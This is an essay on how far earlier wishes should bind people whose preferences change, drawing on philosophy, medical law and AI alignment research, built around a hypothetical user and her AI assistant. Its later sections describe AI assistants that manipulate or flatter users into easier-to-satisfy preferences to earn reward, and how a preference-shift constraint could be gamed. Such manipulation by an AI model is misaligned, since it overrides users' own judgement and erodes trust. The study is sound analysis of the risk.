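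In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary preferences over a longer period, partly to make a test of AI models more realistic. About every two weeks for 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 preferences, including ones about food, risk and planning, on a seven-point scale. In each survey, they also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated those six again in the next survey.

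The researchers had complete ratings for 470 planned events that had taken place or were under way. For 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This figure depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 69.6% at one point and 6.6% at four.

The result suggests that large shifts around planned events are fairly common, but not that the events caused them. The 17.5% leaves out events that people cancelled or delayed, and without those as a comparison we can't tell how many ratings would have moved anyway. The figure also comes from only two surveys, two weeks apart, so some of the shifts may have reversed by the next one. The participants were also unusual, since almost all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

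### Asking again the next day

In history D, someone could simply ask Ana again tomorrow. We can work out how much her answer should count by using conditioning, with invented probabilities. Suppose that after tonight's message there is a 75% chance that she is in a passing mood and a 25% chance that her priorities have really changed. The odds are then 1 to 3 in favour of a real change. Suppose also that she would repeat the request tomorrow with a probability of 90% if her priorities have changed, but only 10% if it was a mood. If she does repeat it,

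new odds = 1/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 3

The probability of a real change has now risen from 25% to 75%. If she says in the morning that she didn't mean it, the probability falls to about 4%.

Repeating the request five minutes later would be much weaker evidence. An angry person will probably still be angry, so the chance that she repeats it might be 90% if she is only in a mood and 95% if she has really changed her mind. The repeat would then raise the probability of a real change only from 25% to 26%. Even if Ana sent the message ten times before midnight, the repeats would add little to the first.

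A third request, on the day after tomorrow, would also be weaker evidence than the second, because a mood that has survived one night may well survive another. If the probability of a third request is 50% for such a mood and 95% for a real change, the odds of a real change rise by a factor of 1.9 rather than nine, to 5.7 to 1, or a probability of about 85%.

The calculation also assumes that a mood and a real change are the only possibilities. Suppose the group may also have been pressing her, and we start with 60% for a mood, 20% for a change she reached freely and 20% for one the group produced. If she would repeat the request with a probability of 90% after either kind of change, then once she repeats it the chance of a mood falls to about 14%, and the other two rise to about 43% each. Waiting has made a mood less likely, but it hasn't helped us tell whether she changed freely or under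 pressure from the group.

### Lasting mistakes and brief insights

A conviction planted by other people can last for life, especially if those people stay close by. Addictions can last for decades, and so can preferences that people have adapted to deprivation. An addict may want the drug every day for ten years and want to quit on only a few of those days, so counting days would favor the craving. Persistence does show that an attitude has a lasting cause, but that cause may be a habit, a dependency or someone else's influence.

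A brief change of mind can also be sound. A smoker who sees a scan of her lungs may resolve to stop, and understand exactly why, but lose her resolve by the weekend. It would be odd to call her resolution just a mood, because she had a good reason to stop and still has it, even though it no longer motivates her.

Some preferences come and go without being either settled or accidental. A man may want to move abroad every February and forget about it every April. He will seem to have made up his mind if someone asks him again the next day, but never to have meant it if they ask three months later. It may be best for him to consider the move in both seasons before he sells his house. How long a preference has to last depends on what would otherwise interrupt it and how hard the decision is to undo.

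In history A, Ana might read the regulator's warning at four o'clock and write to the assistant at five, when her wish is an hour old. Waiting a week to see whether the wish lasts could cost her the savings, but anyone can check today whether the regulator issued the warning.

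## When earlier and later wishes conflict

Suppose that it is September, Ana has a child, and she has kept asking for the fund for three months without anyone pressuring her. Her January plan was just as sincere, and she had thought about it just as hard. Both wishes pass most of the tests described so far, but whoever controls the money can follow only one wish.

People usually follow the later wish without thinking about it. A waiter who hears "soup" and then "no, salad" brings salad. Ana's case is harder because in January she foresaw a message like this one and asked for a refusal.

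### Parfit's young Russian

Parfit (1973) tells a story with the same structure in *Later selves and moral principles*. A nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. Knowing his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

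The person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it. One exception is when the recipient's judgement is clouded. If you make me promise never to give you cigarettes and then beg for one because you are addicted, I can refuse, just as Odysseus's crew can refuse to untie him from the mast. But if nothing clouds the husband's judgement, Parfit thinks the wife can believe she is still bound only if the man she made the promise to is in some sense not the man who is asking.

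Parfit's view of personal identity gives the wife a sense in which her husband is no longer the young man she made her promise to. He thinks a person's survival over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and that the psychological connections can be stronger or weaker. We could divide a life into successive selves when enough has changed, as we divide England's history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. On that division, the young man can't release the wife from her promise, just as a dead person couldn't. Parfit claims that his view of identity makes this more plausible, not that it proves it.

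Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, sides with the older man. The young Russian gave away land that his later self would have owned. If the two are different enough that the older man can't release his wife from her promise, they should also be different enough that the younger man can't give away the older man's property. The wife has aged too, so her own connection to the woman who promised may have weakened. The husband has also kept many of his memories and much of his character, so he should have kept some of the young man's right to release her. Beck adds that if losing one's ideals counts as dying, the wife is now a widow, and a document that requires a wife's consent no longer applies to her.

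The older man could also use an argument from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", and they can't defend themselves against what we do now. A boy who takes up smoking risks giving his later self a painful death, and Parfit thinks this is wrong in the same way as imposing that risk on somebody else. He uses the comparison to criticise imprudence, but the same criticism may apply to an idealist who leaves his older self without an income.

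The story gets some of its force from the young man's generosity. Suppose instead that a harsh young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give the peasants anything, however soft-hearted he became. Most of us would want her to let him give anyway. If so, our reaction to Parfit's version partly reflects which ideals we prefer, so it is weak evidence that earlier selves have special authority.

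### Weighing one self against another

Perhaps neither self has to win outright. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Whichever self is making the decision should act for the whole group, by averaging how much each self values an outcome:

value to the person = Σᵢ (weight of self i) × (value to self i)

The weights add up to 1. Only values need averaging, because a person's present beliefs should already take account of what she used to think.

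In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She values the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. But if she joined the police, she would come to share her colleagues' values and then value that job at 18. If she gives her future values a weight of α and her present values the rest, joining is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α, or 2 + 16α. That is more than the conservation job's 6 only if α is more than 1/4.

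We can do the same for Ana, with invented numbers.

| | Keeping the fund | Paying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana in January | 10 | 4 |
| Ana in September | 3 | 8 |

If w is the weight of the January self, keeping the fund is worth 3 + 7w and paying it out is worth 8 − 4w. Keeping it is better if w is more than 5/11, or about 45%. With equal weights, the January plan is slightly better, at 6.5 to 6.

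Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide anything partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's hopes tip the balance. Past selves make sacrifices too, so Ana's January self has some claim on the money, though probably a modest one if she had only been saving for a few months.

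Before giving a past self any weight, we should check that the person's values have really changed. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values, but terror is stopping him from acting on them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's Pietà, at a time when she expects to live for many more years. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Her request seems to express what she now values. Ana's angry evening is more like Bill's case, and her change after her child's birth is more like Brenda's.

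Pettigrew doesn't want to give all selves equal weight, because that would reward people for adapting to whatever surrounds them. Someone in an oppressive society could try to reduce the oppression or learn to like it, and with equal weights she should learn to like it if she could like it enough. He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to those of the deciding self. For example, Fernando wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity but expects that he will later prefer to leave it to his children. His present self may bind the later one, because the later self's more distant values count for less.

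But this suggestion doesn't help a third party much, because it favours January's values in January and September's in September. The Russian's wife would get one answer on the day she made the promise and another on the day her husband asked her to break it. Without an added rule, the suggestion also doesn't discount a self that other people have manufactured, as in Mele's case of the brainwashed professor.

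Pettigrew admits that his method's results can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming her parent, it is worth 2 to him now and to each of his later selves, and not adopting is worth 1, so he should adopt. But his beliefs about whether she is an introvert or an extrovert will change over time, and so will how much he values each. If he lists the two possibilities separately and combines his present beliefs with his later values, adopting is worth 0. He thinks he can deal with this problem, but it is awkward for a method meant to settle close calls.

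A larger difficulty is that the calculation needs a common unit for the two selves, and their choices don't provide one. Doubling both of Ana's September values, to 6 and 16, would not change her September preferences or any choice she would make. Yet with equal weights, paying out the fund would now win by 10 to 8. Pettigrew proposes scaling the two selves' values to each other by matching intervals. For example, if avoiding an hour of toothache mattered equally to Ana in both months, we could use that as the unit, but we would have to know that it did.

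According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul criticised Pettigrew's account in 2022 partly because of this difficulty. She also objected that he treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. When Ana wonders what motherhood would be like, she wants to know how she herself will live, not how much she owes to some other woman. This seems a good objection to the account as a description of Ana's deliberation. It matters less for the Russian's wife, who has to deal with both men as people other than herself.

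In his later article on autonomy, Pettigrew asks what it could mean for someone with changing values to govern her own life. If she has to endorse her desires when she has them, an addict may count as autonomous. Requiring her to have endorsed them beforehand would rule out many new parents. It is also unclear whether the autonomy that matters belongs to each self or to the whole person. If you install an app that logs you off social media after five minutes, it removes an option that your later self will want. Many philosophers would count that as a loss of autonomy, but your life as a whole may go more as you would like. Pettigrew sets out these problems without claiming to solve them.

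It may help to ask whether the earlier wish will return. With the app, half an hour later you will again wish you had logged off after five minutes, so your earlier and later selves agree against the one in the middle. But the Russian's ideals may never return, in which case his wife would be holding him to them for the rest of his life.

### Interfering with someone who is changing

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when we may try to stop others from choosing a transformative experience. He uses *revelatory autonomy* to mean deciding for oneself to discover, by making such a choice, how one's life will go and who one will become. According to *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, he holds that people have a moral right to do this and that others have a duty not to interfere.

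According to the University of Cambridge, even telling a friend not to take a job or move abroad may breach the duty, though competing considerations such as preventing a murder can outweigh it. Christ's College, Cambridge, reports that Akhlaghi accepts some advice, such as factual information, if the person has asked for it. So if Ana asks a friend what childcare costs, the friend could tell her, but should hesitate before announcing that motherhood will ruin her plans.

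Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right not to undergo transformative experiences. He thinks people are entitled to affirm the lives they have already chosen. The two rights fit together when someone is still deciding whether to change, since both leave the decision to that person. They help less once the change has happened. If the Russian's wife refuses him, she obstructs the man he has become, and if she agrees, she undoes what the young man was trying to make of his life.

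### Dementia and the earlier directive

A person with dementia may be unable to reconsider an earlier decision. Ronald Dworkin discusses this in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using a medical student's account of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture repeatedly, enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that when she was well, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

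Dworkin thinks Margo's directive should be followed. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo had decided that years of dementia would spoil her life. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by such convictions. Margo can no longer form them, so she has made no new decision that could cancel the old one.

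That argument gives earlier wishes no such authority over people who can still decide. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later weakens and asks for one. If he does ask, Dworkin doesn't think respect for his autonomy requires doctors to ignore the request.

Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995. She doubts that most people care as much as he supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life one day at a time. People who sign directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't revise what they wrote. Dresser thinks doctors should look after the patient in front of them, who has an interest in going on with a life she enjoys. If Parfit is right about identity, that patient may be so weakly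 connected to the woman who signed the directive that it is almost a stranger's.

Dresser's point about ignorance seems strong, though less so for someone who has nursed a parent through the disease. Dworkin's argument also applies to fewer patients than it may appear. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, and think they would be mistaken not to value them, even when they need help to act on those values. A man who can't follow the news may still care about being useful to other people. If he does, his present wishes express more than a desire for momentary pleasure, and Dworkin's reason for disregarding them is much weaker.

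The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on such a case in 2020. A 74-year-old woman had left a written request for euthanasia in case of dementia, but once she was ill, she gave conflicting answers about whether she wanted to die. Her doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her and then ended her life. The court held that doctors may act on such a request when the patient can no longer express her will, provided they meet the law's other conditions. Anyone persuaded by Dresser will find the ruling hard to accept.

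### Asking other people to overrule you

In bipolar disorder, a person's earlier outlook usually returns after an episode, which makes binding oneself much easier to justify. During mania, people may hardly sleep, feel wonderful and spend money they will need later. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, asks clinicians to treat the person during an episode even if she objects. Suppose a teacher knows that her episodes begin with three nights of almost no sleep and a wish to give her savings away. While she is well, she writes down these signs, the treatment she wants, and when it should stop. When the signs appear, her clinicians can act earlier than they normally would.

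The Netherlands has allowed such directives since 2008, and new rules came into force in 2020. Someone aged 16 or over who is able to weigh their own interests can draw up a directive with the clinician responsible for their care. The directive sets out when compulsory care should begin and what it may involve. A judge still has to authorise the care, which must be meant to prevent serious harm, including serious financial damage.

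English law gives people much less power to bind themselves. In 2003, the High Court considered the case of a young woman too ill to speak for herself. As a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed a directive refusing blood, which was to stay in force until she revoked it in writing. She never did, but she had since become engaged to a Muslim man and promised to convert. Mr Justice Munby held that the directive no longer applied. He added that people can't make such directives irrevocable, and that any restriction they place on their own power to revoke them is void.

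In a study published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people in the UK with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives. Of the 565 people who explained their views in writing, 463 (82%) supported the directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. Among the supporters, 411 (89%) said their main reason was that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Some who objected thought that their decisions during an episode were valid, or that the directives could violate human rights.

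These participants chose to take part and reported their own diagnoses, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with the disorder, but their reasons are still informative. Most supporters wanted protection from a temporary influence, like the sirens' song. Their answers don't show that people want others to hold them to values they have given up for good.

### What doctors and courts check

When a patient's wishes change, doctors usually begin by asking whether she can make the decision now. In 1988, Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso identified four abilities this requires: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to her, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice.

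Appreciation is the least obvious of these. In 1978, a court in Tennessee considered the case of Mary Northern, who had gangrene in both feet and refused an amputation. She could talk sensibly about many things, but she insisted that her feet were black from soot or dirt. The court decided that she lacked the capacity to refuse. In 1993, an English court considered a man, known as C, who had schizophrenia and believed he had once been a great doctor. He refused to have a gangrenous foot amputated, although the surgeon gave him only a 15% chance of surviving without the operation. The court upheld his refusal because he understood what the doctors had told him, believed it, and had weighed it up. The cases show that a diagnosis or a strange belief can't settle whether someone has capacity, because that depends on whether the belief affects the decision.

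Testing for the four abilities also doesn't show whether a new wish is better than the old one. A capable patient can change her mind for a silly reason, and under English law an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for competence should rise with the harm likely to follow from the choice. A feverish patient needs to show very little competence to accept an antibiotic for meningitis, but much more to refuse it. Critics such as Mark Wicclair find it odd that a person with the same grasp of the facts could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. They also worry that doctors will call patients incompetent simply for disagreeing with them.

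The rule is easier to defend if it concerns how much evidence of ability is needed, rather than how much ability. People check the account number twice before transferring £20,000 but not before transferring £20, although copying the digits is no harder. Similarly, a doctor can require the same abilities for both answers but look harder for them when a mistake would be fatal. Someone still has to judge which outcome would be worse, which is usually easy with meningitis, but Ana's own judgment about her fund differs between January and September.

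A person can have all four abilities and still be under someone else's control. English courts hearing disputes over wills distinguish persuasion from coercion. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge said that a person making a will may be led but not driven. He allowed appeals to her affection or pity, but not pressure that overpowers her without convincing her.

Under California's legal definition of undue influence, which also applies to wills, courts consider how vulnerable the person was, what authority the other party had over her, what tactics that party used, and whether the result was fair. The tactics include controlling whom she sees, what she can find out or how much she sleeps, and making changes in haste or in secret. An unfair result isn't enough by itself, which is sensible, because otherwise a court could overturn any will whose bequests it thought unfair. Judges often also compare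 the new will with earlier ones and ask whether the person had independent advice.

Influence can undermine medical decisions in the same way. In 1992, the English Court of Appeal heard the case of T, a pregnant woman who had been injured in a car accident. T was not a Jehovah's Witness, but she refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, who was one. The court found that the refusal was not binding, partly because of the mother's influence. It said judges should consider how far pain, tiredness or drugs had weakened the patient's will, and how close the patient was to the person persuading her.

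### Ana's request to be refused

Doctors and courts would not assume that Ana's January request was sound just because it came first or seemed prudent. If her father had stood over her while she wrote it, because he wanted her to buy a house near his, it would deserve the same suspicion as a will dictated by its main beneficiary.

Even if nobody influenced her and she was fully capable, her request is much vaguer than a Dutch directive. She told the assistant to refuse if she ever asked to spend the fund, but she didn't say what she was afraid of, how long the refusal should last or what would end it. She most likely wanted protection from impulses, and if so, the request clearly covers her angry evening in history D.

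It doesn't fit history A well, since moving savings out of a company that may fail isn't spending them. Buchanan and Brock's rule would also require very little evidence before someone moved the money to a safer account, because the move is low-risk and easy to reverse.

In history C, the group has controlled whom Ana sees, a tactic on California's list. Even without the January message, that would be a reason to delay the payment and find a way for her to talk to someone independent. The message strengthens the case for delay by showing that she had a settled plan before the group arrived. If she still wanted the money after some weeks away from the group, with access to her friends and the facts, the case for refusing would be much weaker.

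History B is the closest to Parfit's story, but the January self has a weaker case than the young Russian. Nobody made Ana a solemn promise, nobody stands to gain from a refusal as the peasants stood to gain the land, and a refusal would hurt Ana herself, who is now asking for the money. She is capable, so the earlier instruction has no authority over her even under Dworkin's argument. The January self would have a somewhat better case if Ana had written, "Refuse even if I have a child and stop caring about the house," because that would show she had foreseen this change and rejected it. But she would still have been guessing about a life she had not yet lived, and a refusal with no end date would bind her to that guess for as long as the fund existed.

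## Changes that an AI system helped to cause

In history E, Ana has no news, no baby and no trouble with a group. For weeks her assistant has praised the idea of spending the money now, and in June she asks for the fund. A court that suspected undue influence would look at what the other party had done to her. Here the other party is the assistant, which also controls the money and must decide whether her request counts.

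A system that aims to satisfy its user's latest preference can succeed by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide. If its developers reward it only for how satisfied she ends up, both methods earn the same reward. This is a reason to doubt that the assistant is entitled to follow the June message, even though a later judgement normally replaces an earlier one.

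Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging good habits, so it soothes them, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified.

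### Preferences that the AI can alter

AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and the system takes an action that affects the next state. A reward function scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function normally stays the same throughout.

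Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, an action can change the person as well as the world. The model specifies the probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here, s is the state of the world, θ is the person's state of mind, and a is the AI's action. The primes mark the next step. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and any of these functions can score any step. So the model can represent both what Ana thinks today about a week under the assistant's influence and what she would think during that week.

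The state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that a change due only to new beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function. But current methods of learning what people want can't reliably tell these two kinds of change apart, so a system that relies on them may treat Ana's bad news in history A much like her new priorities in history B.

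Suppose that each week, for ten weeks, the assistant either does its ordinary work and leaves Ana's plans alone, or encourages her to spend the fund. Ana originally values a week of being left alone at 1 and a week of encouragement at 0. The first week of encouragement changes her preferences, so that she values a week of encouragement at 3 and a week without it at 0. The new preferences last as long as the encouragement does.

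| Preferences used for scoring | Leave her alone for ten weeks | Encourage her for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start of each week | 10 | 0 + 9 × 3 = 27 |
| Her original ones throughout | 10 | 0 |
| The new ones throughout | 0 | 30 |

Encouragement scores 27 to the alternative's 10 by the preferences she has at the time, but 0 to 10 by the preferences she had before the assistant began influencing her. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. In such a case, someone has to decide which preferences to score by before calling any policy best.

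Rewarding the assistant for the total in the first row over a long enough period gives it an incentive to manipulate Ana, even if nobody instructs it to. Over one week, leaving her alone scores higher than encouragement, 1 to 0, but over two weeks encouragement scores higher, 3 to 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person would give a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could, a system that adds up scores as they come will have an incentive to change her, provided it looks far enough ahead.

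### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system. The third column shows the recommendation for Ana under each one, assuming she would have kept her original preferences if the assistant had left her alone.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Result for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana's each week, for that week | Encourage, 27 to 10 | Rewards making her easier to please |
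| Final reward | Ana's at the end, for every week | Encourage, 30 to 10 | Ignores any objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Ana's at the start, for every week | Leave alone, 10 to 0 | Can hold her to outdated preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Leave alone, 10 to 0 | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana's each week, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | May permit little besides inaction |
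| Myopic reward | Ana's this week, for this week only | Leave alone, 1 to 0 | Misses harm that comes later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward and final reward are closest to common practice. Recommender systems that count clicks use the preferences people have as they click. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of finished replies, which resembles final reward because the reply has already affected the person judging it. A reply that wins that person over gets a good score even if it is a poor reply. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree.

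Scoring everything by Ana's original preferences protects her in this example only because the assistant learned them before it influenced her. If it had first learned her preferences in the third week, it would have treated the wish for encouragement as original and tried to preserve it. This method would also have the assistant hold her to her January priorities even after she had a child.

Initial reward can even push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life. Judged by his original preferences, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant should do the same, because without it Derek would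 have kept his ambition and never tested it. The same holds under privileged reward if the designers decide that the ambition reflects who Derek really is.

A system that looks only one step ahead won't make long plans to change someone, but it can still use influence that brings an immediate reward. A misleading headline gets a click today, but the site later loses its readers' trust. If Ana had enjoyed the assistant's encouragement from the first evening, an assistant that looked only one step ahead would have supplied it. A system that looked further ahead would take the lost trust into account, but it would also have reason to use slower kinds of influence, so no choice of time span removes the problem.

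Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. Any encouragement is worse than doing nothing by Ana's original preferences, so the assistant has to leave her alone. That seems right in her case, but the same rule would also block treatment for someone with an addiction if the treatment was worse than nothing by the preferences they have while addicted.

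The two most cautious objectives also depend on knowing what doing nothing would be. For a recommender system, it could perhaps mean showing people a random selection. Inaction is harder to define when Ana asks for her money, because refusing leaves her without it and paying leaves her without a fund. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline can be difficult to define, and recommend more caution where it is.

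### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Two of Carroll and colleagues' examples suggest that no formula of this kind could settle the matter. In one, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is lying tired on the couch. She doesn't want nudges, but once she is energised she will favour them, even for times when she is tired.

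The two cases have exactly the same structure and scores, yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Any objective that depends only on the scores has to treat the cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. A better model would include whatever makes the cases different, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories, but the different verdicts would then depend on those added facts, and someone has to decide which facts matter.

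Later work has mostly focused on this gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers having AI systems serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. That approach deals with mistaken beliefs but not with how to help someone whose informed preferences change through drift, choice or transformation. Avoiding unwanted shifts would require an account of which changes are legitimate, such as Ammann's test of whether the person could direct the change and stop it. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) extends the worry to groups. A group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system could do better by making its users' preferences more alike.

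### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP but think ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. In their view, AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit how the systems do it. Kanwal and Tran separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, and divide the preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. The system then tries to improve her estimated well-being within five constraints.

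1. Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, added up over time.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is, at the end, with the course things took.
3. Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
4. Epistemic integrity forbids making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
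5. Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

The second constraint has a serious weakness. It requires

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's final state of preference, D is her dissatisfaction with τ judged from that state, and ε is the most the designers will tolerate. Suppose they set ε at 1. If the assistant's encouragement only half persuades Ana, she may look back with a dissatisfaction of 4, and the assistant has broken the rule. If it persuades her completely, she looks back with a dissatisfaction of 0, and it has kept the rule. An assistant that had already half persuaded her could therefore comply by finishing the job. Frankfurt's theory had the same trouble with thorough manipulators.

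Kanwal and Tran intend the constraints to work together, so perhaps another one would detect the assistant's influence. The inner coherence constraint might do so during the change, while Ana's new wants conflict with her old values. But we would also expect a new mother reconsidering her plans to have weeks of inner conflict, and an assistant that worked on her values first might cause less of it.

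Epistemic integrity would rule out lying to Ana, but not repeatedly telling her that she deserved to enjoy her money, since Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint to factual errors and not to disagreements about value. Empowerment should make the assistant reluctant to empty a fund that took months to build, but this constraint matters most when the assistant's estimate of her preferences is uncertain or unstable. After a thorough manipulation, the estimate may look certain and stable because she asks for the same thing every day and gives the same reasons.

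Bounded influence has the best chance, because it doesn't depend on what Ana now thinks. Suppose we measure her wish to spend on a scale of 0 to 10, and each week of encouragement moves it another half point away from where it would otherwise have been. Over six weeks, the weekly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which add up to 10.5. If the designers had set a limit of 8 on this total, the assistant would have exceeded it in the sixth week, no matter how content Ana was.

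To run this check, someone has to know what Ana would have wanted without the encouragement, which nobody observed. The limit also applies to the amount of influence regardless of its quality, so it could allow a few well-placed lies and rule out an honest conversation that changed her life. Because the formula compares average preferences, an assistant equally likely to push her towards spending or saving could change her a great deal in either case without changing the average. Kanwal and Tran don't claim to have a complete solution. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention serves people badly when their preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction.

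### Whether accurate information is enough

Experiments on persuasion give some reason to doubt that the assistant could avoid most of this by persuading only with information, even though a change of mind that follows from Ana hearing the facts looks like the reasoned change in history A.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave the models various strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive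 as they could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

AI systems were often less accurate when they gave more information. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so few participants could have checked many claims in that time.

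However, the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information. So even a system that perfectly obeyed a rule like epistemic integrity might keep most of its persuasive power. The assistant could tell Ana twenty true things about how much people enjoy travelling while they are young, and nothing about rents. Her new beliefs might all be accurate and still give her a lopsided picture.

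*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that quantity matters. The researchers compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first study, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with the system that had out-persuaded them, and limited one version of the AI to human speed and length. That version's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate study, AI without those limits was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

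None of these systems was an assistant that someone had used for months, and opinions about policy may be easier to shift than plans for a house. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, whereas Ana's assistant may have started praising her idea only because she responded well to praise. But in the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. So if Ana's wish to spend lasts until July, that is only weak evidence that it would have arisen without the assistant.

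### What happens in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for related problems in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which a user was in danger of forming false beliefs, making value judgements that weren't authentically her own, or acting against her values.

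A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they rated how far the user handed them over to the AI. If Claude helped someone work out her own values and offered several perspectives, the rating was "none". Occasionally asking its opinion on values was "mild", and regularly using it to judge right and wrong was "moderate". "Severe" meant systematically handing over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Another Claude model assigned the ratings. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

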